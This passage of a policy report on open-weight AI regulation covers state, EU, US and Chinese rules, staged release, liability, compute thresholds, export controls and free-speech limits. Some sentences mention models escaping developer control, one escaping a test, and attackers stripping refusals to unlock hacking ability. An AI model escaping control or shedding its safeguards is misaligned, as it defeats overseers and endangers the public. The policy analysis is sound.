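| Verified users only | A dangerous ability | Whoever approves the recipients | That recipients are trustworthy and can guard the weights |
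| Liability | Harm after release | The developer, then a court | That it took reasonable care |
| Licensing | A planned release of an advanced model | A regulator | That the model is safe enough |
| Ban above a threshold | Crossing the threshold | Lawmakers, in advance | That the model falls below it |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By the time a developer deploys such a model, the developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise its risk assessments. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and a large developer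 that breaks the law can be penalised up to $1 million per violation.

The law neither exempts open-weight models nor adds duties for them. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes letting others modify or copy a model. But no official can stop a release. A company whose own framework allowed it could disclose that an altered version of its model was very good at hacking and publish the weights the same day.

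New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's law, so New York also relies on disclosure and has no special rule for open weights.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the harm must come from a single incident. Ten thousand separate ransomware attacks could therefore do far more than $1 billion of damage in total without meeting the definition, although such attacks are one of the likelier ways for criminals to use an open model.

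California adopted disclosure rules after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It was especially demanding for open-weight developers because they would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from altered copies, unless the alteration involved a great deal of further training. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes a later shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

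Two months before the veto, the US Commerce Department published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. The department found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it. AISI has since produced such evidence on hacking, but nobody has done the same for biology.

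### Mandatory testing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences with commercial restrictions, so Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because its licence sets an extra condition for large hosts.

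The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, including adversarially, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

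Developers do not need EU approval before releasing a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer withdraw a model, but by then other people will have copies of the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on open models, because developers can hardly monitor these models after release.

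The US government also reviews models before release, but the programme the White House settled on in August is voluntary and covers closed models. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only", because a company that refused would risk export controls or some other intervention. The programme has since become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and says the administration's approach already amounts to requiring approval before release.

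Their account mentions no change for open models, so the August exclusion apparently still stands. That would let a company avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is riskier for everyone else. Few companies would give away a valuable model for that reason alone, but those that already planned to publish have no federal review to pass.

Some developers of closed models want Congress to require testing. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for national rules based on what models can do, with independent assessments and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. Anthropic sent lawmakers a draft bill in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing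 or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

A testing requirement is only as effective as the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal that relied on CAISI, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The proposal also assumed that private assessors would do much of the testing. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Including open-weight developers would add more models, and each would take longer to test because testers would also have to examine altered versions.

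### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a model to a few testers first, then sell access through an API, and publish the weights last. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that AI safety institutes and standards bodies set the safety thresholds for each stage and that governments enforce them. They mainly object that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

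Tse and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure in their November 2026 framework for frontier open-weight models. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer an API while considering the weights |
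| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for unacceptable harm | Suspend release and evaluate again |

Tse and colleagues base the zone on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. An unchanged model could therefore move from red to yellow if hospitals repaired their software or DNA suppliers checked every order. It could also move from yellow to red, but if that happened after publication, it would be too late to affect the release.

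The framework is voluntary, and each developer judges its own models. Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, because security partners tested it before Zhipu offered wider access and finally released the weights. Several of Tse's co-authors work for Zhipu. But the published model had weak safeguards and was very good at hacking, so it is hard to see how it could belong in the green zone. The example suggests that a developer can follow the stages and still publish a dangerous model.

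In the early stages of a release, when a company sells access through an API, it learns how customers use a screened model but very little about what criminals could do with an altered copy. To find that out, it has to run adversarial tests during the same period. A delay also gives defenders time to repair software. A law could set a fixed delay for this purpose, such as six months between API access and publication of the weights, without requiring a regulator to judge each model. However, that delay would be too long for harmless models and probably too short for any model that could help make a pathogen.

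The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) also favours scheduled releases, but as a way to get more open models published. American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute would limit that protection to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

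This is a sensible way to combine testing with the benefits of openness, because it gives closed laboratories a reason to publish models they would otherwise keep private. It could also distort the testing. A laboratory that didn't want to publish would be pleased if its model failed, so evaluators would have to watch for companies that exaggerated danger as well as those that hid it. A laboratory that didn't need the protection could ignore the arrangement.

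### Weights for verified users

A developer could also share weights only with users it has vetted. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could then run the model on its own machines. Tse and colleagues include such controlled downloads among the alternatives to full release.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online.

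The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient has the same small chance of leaking the weights in a year, and they act independently, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance for each recipient)^(number of recipients).

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent with 50 recipients and about 63 per cent with 1,000. Better security would lower both figures. Controlled downloads could therefore work for a few dozen biology laboratories, but not for every hospital or start-up that might benefit. Someone also has to choose the recipients, which brings back the concern about companies deciding who may use powerful AI.

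### Making developers pay for harm

Liability rules let developers decide whether to publish a model but make them pay if it causes harm. The hardest problem for open models is deciding who is responsible for an altered copy. SB 1047 would have given the original developer a duty of care over most altered copies. A draft statute by Ball, the OpenAI policy official, instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. That is fair to a company whose customer carelessly adapts its model, but if an anonymous programmer removes a model's refusals, victims could have nobody to sue.

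In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers of the most capable models. They were also considering a government power to block releases, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court. No text had been published, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care could restrict open-weight releases tightly if courts decided that a careful developer wouldn't publish a model whose safeguards are easy to remove, but it could have very little effect if they accepted the defense that every other developer did the same.

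Even a strict liability rule deters too little when the harm could exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 million wants to publish a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $5 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker had used.

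### Licences, blocking powers and bans

A testing law with a power to block lets a developer publish unless the government objects, while a licensing law makes it wait for permission. The difference matters most when results are ambiguous or the agency is slow, because a developer that hears nothing can publish under the first system but not the second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models, before policy moved towards published safety frameworks.

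Senator Adam Schiff brought licensing back to Congress on 3 December 2026 when he announced the MONITOR Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act is one of three serious federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare, none of which has become law.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
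| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Government must approve advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Open weights | July text can treat publishing them as a major change to a model | Not mentioned in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Not mentioned in that comparison or the sponsors' announcement |

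The original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan in July, has the most detail on open weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A company that had sold access to a model for months might therefore have to publish a new report on it by the time it released the weights. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill would also have let officials suspend a model's development or deployment.

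That bill puts the heaviest duties on the richest companies. Licensed assessors would examine only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds would cover the largest closed laboratories but probably exclude most companies that specialise in open weights. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would still have to publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit.

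Under the July text, a developer assessing marginal risk also doesn't have to count information that the public can already get in similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. An American company therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the same one. Without this exception, each release in a series could look harmless because it was only slightly more dangerous than the one before. But the exception also means officials might block an American model that adds no risk beyond that of models people can already download.

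Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte does not formally back it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the current three with a Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues also describe a rule making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. That rule would fit a model that escapes from a test, but it fits much less well when a criminal deliberately uses a downloaded model to rob a bank.

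The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. AISI estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months, so by that estimate they would match today's best closed models well before then. An emergency order also works on weights only if officials learn of the danger before publication, which is unlikely if nobody has to tell them that a release is coming.

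If the two newer bills apply to any kind of release, they cover open weights without mentioning them. They would still need to specify which version of the model testers should examine, because a model that meets a government standard with its refusals intact could fail it badly once they are removed.

A flat ban above a threshold requires no case-by-case judgement. Developers would know the rule in advance, and no regulator could give in to lobbying over a particular model. But developers would have less reason to look for durable safeguards, because finding one wouldn't win them permission to release. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills contains a flat ban on open weights.

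### Where to put the threshold

Each of these rules except liability needs a threshold that separates the models it covers from the rest. Lawmakers usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a company can estimate it before training starts. The usual approximation for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data.

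DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 competed with some of the best closed models of its day. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. Later training adds to the total, but K3 may well fall below the American thresholds even though it was the largest open-weight model yet.

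Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a certain hacking ability halved every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A regulator would then want to lower the compute threshold to keep covering models with that ability, but the July FRONTIER text lets officials only raise it.

Operation counts can also greatly understate the computing behind a small distilled model's abilities, because they leave out the training of the large model it was distilled from. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A regulator would still have to prove that distillation had taken place, which can be hard, as the dispute over Kimi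 K3 shows.

Compute thresholds can also catch harmless models. A company might use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that has no virology in its training data and is poor at hacking. Özcan and colleagues still consider size a useful rough guide, because some of the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Exempting tiny models from expensive tests makes sense, but regulators shouldn't use a size limit to decide whether a larger model is safe to publish.

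Regulators could instead set the threshold by what a model does in tests.

| Threshold | Main advantage | Dangerous models it misses | Models it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know it early | Efficient and distilled ones | Large ones without dangerous abilities |
| Tested abilities | Measures the danger more directly | Ones whose refusals hide what they can do | Ones that do well in tests but fail at real tasks |
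| Abilities after adversarial alteration | Includes what attackers could bring out | Ones that a better attacker could improve further | Ones that add nothing to existing tools |

For an open model, the threshold should apply to altered versions, since attackers can remove the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. Testing only the changes that ordinary users could make will underestimate the danger even from them, because they can download a copy that a professional team has altered.

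Testing altered versions costs more, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. A small company might struggle to pay for that, especially if it had to repeat the test for each new version. A workable rule could use cheap ability tests to select models for closer study, whatever their training compute. Government testers could then alter and examine those few.

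### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company, Heron, has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Heron earns $200 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over the past three years. The model refuses nearly all hacking requests with its safeguards on, but after outside testers alter it, it is as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Heron wants to publish the weights next month under a licence with no restrictions.

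California's law doesn't apply, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations. Heron can publish without telling anyone what the testers found.

In the EU, the model is over the threshold for systemic risk, so Heron's free licence doesn't exempt it. Heron has to notify the Commission, test the model adversarially and reduce the risks. It doesn't need permission to publish, but releasing a model that it knew anyone could turn into an excellent hacking tool would be a serious legal risk. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it has also promised to release the model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. Heron would probably delay the release, and might offer a hosted version instead of the weights.

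Under Tse and colleagues' framework, the zone depends on the altered version, and Heron's model would be yellow or red. Heron should withhold the weights and at most offer the model to screened customers. But the framework has no penalties, and a company short of money might persuade itself that the model was green.

Now suppose Heron had been less efficient and used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with exactly the same abilities.

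| Rules | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No duties | Short public report, then free to publish |
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction, with possible action by the Commission | The same |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Weights held back, if Heron is honest | The same |

The less efficient version would also come under the July FRONTIER text, and Heron would be large enough to need a risk framework and a yearly audit, though not an independent assessment. If a competitor then distilled Heron's hosted model into one that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the copy would fall below the EU's threshold as well. The Commission could still designate the copy because of its abilities, but someone would have to discover those abilities through testing before the competitor published the weights.

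## Restrictions after publication and across borders

Rules that apply before release come too late for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. American rules would not have stopped their Chinese developers from publishing them anyway. The US government can still regulate the people and companies that distribute, run or buy such models, and restrict access to the chips that Chinese laboratories need to train the next ones.

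### What a government can still reach

Most people download model weight files from Hugging Face, an American company that would have to obey a lawful order to take them down. But anyone who already has the files can share them through a foreign site or a peer-to-peer network, where users send files directly to one another with no central server to shut down.

Most people who run a large model themselves have to rent chips, so cloud companies could check who they are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The administration changed before the department finished the rule. Identity checks would stop some criminals, but a cloud company can't easily tell whether a customer is running Kimi or forecasting the weather without inspecting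 the work, which hospitals and banks would object to.

Third-party hosts are easier to police because they advertise the models they sell. A government could forbid them to sell a model, or let them continue if they check customers' identities, screen requests and keep records. The milder rule would keep the model available to honest customers and restore much of the protection that a developer's own API provides.

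| Point of control | What an order could do | Whom it would hinder | Whom it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Remove the files | Curious people and inexperienced criminals | Anyone who has a copy or knows where to find one |
| Cloud companies | Check identities and end rentals | Criminals who need rented chips | Gangs that rent abroad or under false names, and states |
| Third-party hosts | Stop selling the model, or screen requests | People who can't run their own copy | Users of foreign hosts and of self-run copies |
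| Business users | Stop using the model | Dishonest employees, at most | Nearly all attackers |
| Government buyers | Keep the model out of official systems | Someone exploiting a flaw in the model to reach official data | Anyone using the model to attack from outside |

Rules for businesses and government buyers mainly protect the buyer from the model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the prompt touched on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A ministry has good reason to avoid such a model, but that won't stop a criminal from using it to attack the ministry.

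### What became of the July proposals

Axios reported that most of the measures US officials were discussing in July 2026 had already failed inside the administration the year before. Four months later, few had made much progress.

| Measure | What it would do | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Make exporters get a licence before supplying a developer | Zhipu listed in January 2025; no listings since over distillation or open models |
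| Sanctions | Forbid Americans to deal with a developer | Raised by Bessent in July, none imposed |
| Procurement rules | Keep Chinese models out of government systems | Narrow limits in force, broader bills in Congress |
| Security advisory | Warn companies about Chinese laboratories | Dropped in 2025, still only an option in August 2026 |
| Liability for hosts | Make hosts guarantee security and pay for breaches | The same |
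| Supply-chain rule | Bar American companies from hosting the models | Drafted and dropped in 2025, still only an option in August 2026 |

Zhipu's case suggests that an Entity List designation doesn't cut off American access to a developer's models, although one of Axios's sources expected it to. The list controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading a model sends the company nothing, so Hugging Face could use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in even though Zhipu was on the list. A designation might still scare cautious businesses away, and it would hurt a developer that needed American chips.

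Diplomacy has also hindered restrictions. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. In July, Uren thought it almost certain that the administration would list some Chinese companies to protect American models. Reuters reported that, as of 20 November, officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

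Sanctions would go further, because they forbid Americans to do any business with the target. Their effect on an open model would depend on its licence. A large American host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell Kimi K3, and sanctions would make that agreement illegal. If a licence has no such condition, a company can host the model without any contact with its developer.

In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned a piece of published software, Tornado Cash, which hides where cryptocurrency comes from and which North Korean hackers had used to launder money. Use of the program fell sharply but never stopped, because it ran on a network that nobody could switch off. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block the parts of the program that nobody owned or could change, and the department lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Sanctions on a company like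 Moonshot would be easier to defend in court than sanctions on its weights.

The emergency powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Just Security suggests that a company whose model has been copied should instead complain to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. That would be a sensible way to settle a dispute over distillation, but it wouldn't address a dangerous model trained without copying another company's.

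Congress has gone furthest in restricting government purchasing. According to Zhou, a House bill introduced in October, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would require a similar ban at the Pentagon and extend it to models fine-tuned or distilled from the restricted ones. An American software company with federal customers might then drop Qwen from all its products rather than maintain two versions.

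These rules would be hard to comply with because a buyer can't always tell which model a product uses. Reuters found that even a US government website for searching proposed federal regulations used an Alibaba model, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

The 2025 proposal on liability would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters had no hidden flaws, so the proposal would have worked much like a ban. Hosts currently promise very little; Just Security quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that models Microsoft does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Because the proposal covered security breaches, it might not have made a host pay when a customer used the model to rob someone else.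 A rule meant to prevent misuse would make hosts liable for failing to screen their customers' requests.

The supply-chain rule has the clearest legal precedents. The Commerce Department can restrict technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. It used this power in June 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Just Security argues that Commerce could also use it to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models.

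However, Commerce could make Kaspersky's software nearly useless by stopping its updates, without ordering anyone to delete it, while a downloaded model keeps working without updates. The power also covers only adversary countries, so it wouldn't apply to an equally dangerous model from Mistral or Amazon.

The disclosure plan that officials discussed in November would not restrict anyone. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers, so it might have little trouble posting that on its website. Just Security considers such labels meaningless unless the government also publishes thorough tests of the models. Congress has not passed a law, but two committee chairmen have put pressure on companies by sending letters about Chinese models to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

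### Export controls and the June 2026 order

American export controls on weights have so far targeted closed models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since restricting a model would achieve little if anyone could download a better one. Each major open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

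The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. A year later it applied export controls to a model that customers could access only through a server.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

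It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under American rules, an export usually means sending goods, software or technology abroad, or releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. When a customer in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, the answer goes to Berlin but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. For years the Commerce Department had advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not in itself an export of the software. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, but this would justify controls on those answers more easily than on every conversation. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to let Commerce control remote use of American chips, which suggests that they doubt existing law is enough.

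Commerce lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes this as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the reason, but the government may also have lifted the order because it got the safeguards it wanted.

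Whatever its legal merits, the order took two models away from every customer. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights a month earlier, the same letter could have shut down Anthropic's own service, but people with copies and foreign hosts could have kept using the model. Anthropic also couldn't have offered to add safeguards to those copies in return for having the order lifted.

### Whether only honest firms would obey

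The most common objection to a use ban is that only law-abiding firms would obey it. MacCarthy answers that pushing a model underground still reduces access to it. Historical evidence partly supports both views.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, but copies of PGP soon spread abroad, and anyone there who badly wanted the program could get it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charging him. Supporters later took the code out of the country as printed books and scanned it back into computers.

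But the same controls greatly affected the encryption ordinary people used. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, obeyed the law and gave foreign customers a version with much weaker encryption. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by it in about eight days. The controls cut access, as MacCarthy would predict, but mostly for honest people who would have been safer with the stronger version.

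The State Department had less success in May 2013, when it ordered a Texas group to take down its plans for a 3D-printable pistol. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

Better evidence exists on film and music piracy, which economists have measured. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 mostly sent people to other piracy sites. But when courts ordered 53 sites blocked in 2014, piracy fell, and the affected users increased their visits to legal subscription sites by 7 to 12 per cent. A ban can work on casual users if it covers most of the easy sources at once. Removing Kimi from Hugging Face but leaving it on a dozen other sites would probably achieve little.

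A large model is less convenient to pirate than a film. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection, and a stranger sharing a copy might have tampered with it. These obstacles are real for a teenager but would hardly delay a ransomware gang.

How much that matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that a ban stops nine out of ten would-be criminals from getting a model. If 1,000 people would have used it for ransomware, about 100 still do, and the damage falls by roughly 90 per cent. Now suppose that ten people would have used a more dangerous model to make a pathogen. If each of them independently has a one-in-ten chance of getting it despite the ban, then

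chance that at least one gets the model = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

The ban still helps, because without it all ten would have had the model. But people planning mass murder would probably try harder than the average thief, so the true figure could be higher. MacCarthy's answer is a good one for ordinary cybercrime, where most of the benefit comes from reducing the number of criminals. It is weaker for biological weapons, which are the strongest reason for a ban.

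Enforcement would also be easier in the first hours after a release, before many people had copied the model. But a government could act that fast only if it already knew the model was dangerous, in which case it should try to act before the release.

### The free-speech objection

An American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Opponents could argue that publishing software communicates ideas. They could also call a licensing system a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before people speak. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

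The closest precedents also come from the dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the instructions that programmers write.

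A government that wanted to ban weights would rather cite a 2001 case about a program for unlocking DVDs. Film studios had won an order forbidding the hacker magazine *2600* to post the program. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A ban on weights that could help someone make a virus would have a similar justification, and the harm it aimed to prevent would be more serious.

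Weights also look less like speech than source code does. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody wrote Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers or can read them as a statement. One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them to share results and other researchers study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

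In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required protections of this kind. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and prove that the film was unprotected speech. An AI regulator could similarly be allowed to block a release for a few weeks but then have to convince a judge that the danger was real. Rules that let the regulator delay a release for a year without giving reasons would be much more likely to fail in court.

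The government's reasons for a restriction would also matter in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, relying on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. Just Security proposes official tests of Chinese models that would measure their agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's ideology as well as their security. A ban based on a model's answers about Tiananmen Square would penalise a point of view, and would be much harder to defend than one based on the damage the model could do to a power station.

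### What Beijing may do

Constitutional arguments of this kind would hardly restrain the Chinese government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights but had not decided, at the time of writing, how to balance openness and control. In July, Xi told an AI conference that countries should encourage openness but also keep AI secure and controllable.

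According to Webster, Beijing has allowed open releases so far because they put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and engineers to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. Open releases also suit companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the state already watches Chinese internet users closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks the danger of cyberattacks on China is more likely to change it. When he wrote in August, Kimi K3 was still far behind the American models at hacking. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since come much closer, so Beijing now has more reason to worry.

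On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry partly wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

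According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the strictest category would ban exports only of core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Technology that is already public, including through open-source release, would be exempt. The American rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights.

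Kimi K3 would therefore stay free to download. Moonshot might need a licence to publish a successor that contained restricted technology, but it could sell foreigners access to that model through its API. Chinese officials, like many Western safety advocates, would find a hosted model easier to accept than a downloadable one.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply, not a decision to do so. Events so far support that interpretation, since K3.1 Pro, the open model most capable at hacking, was on Hugging Face within three weeks of the draft.

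Chinese controls could stop Moonshot before it published anything, which no American law can do. But Beijing would use them to protect Chinese interests. It might keep a model in China because it was valuable to the Chinese army, or allow the release of one that threatened hospitals in other countries more than those in China.

### Chips as an earlier point of action

Washington has more influence over the chips used to train Chinese models than over the models themselves. A laboratory needs thousands of these chips, and they are physical objects that suppliers can refuse to sell and customs officers can seize. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

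On 24 November Commerce announced it was adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Commerce did not allege in its rule that any diversion had happened. One of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba makes Qwen, but the listing concerned hardware rather than any model the company had published.

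Chinese laboratories can also use chips abroad over the internet without importing them. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that officials have been preparing a rule against this. Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

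A rough calculation shows what that would mean for defenders. A laboratory's newest public model falls further behind the frontier until the next one replaces it, so

average distance behind the frontier = lag at release + half the interval between releases.

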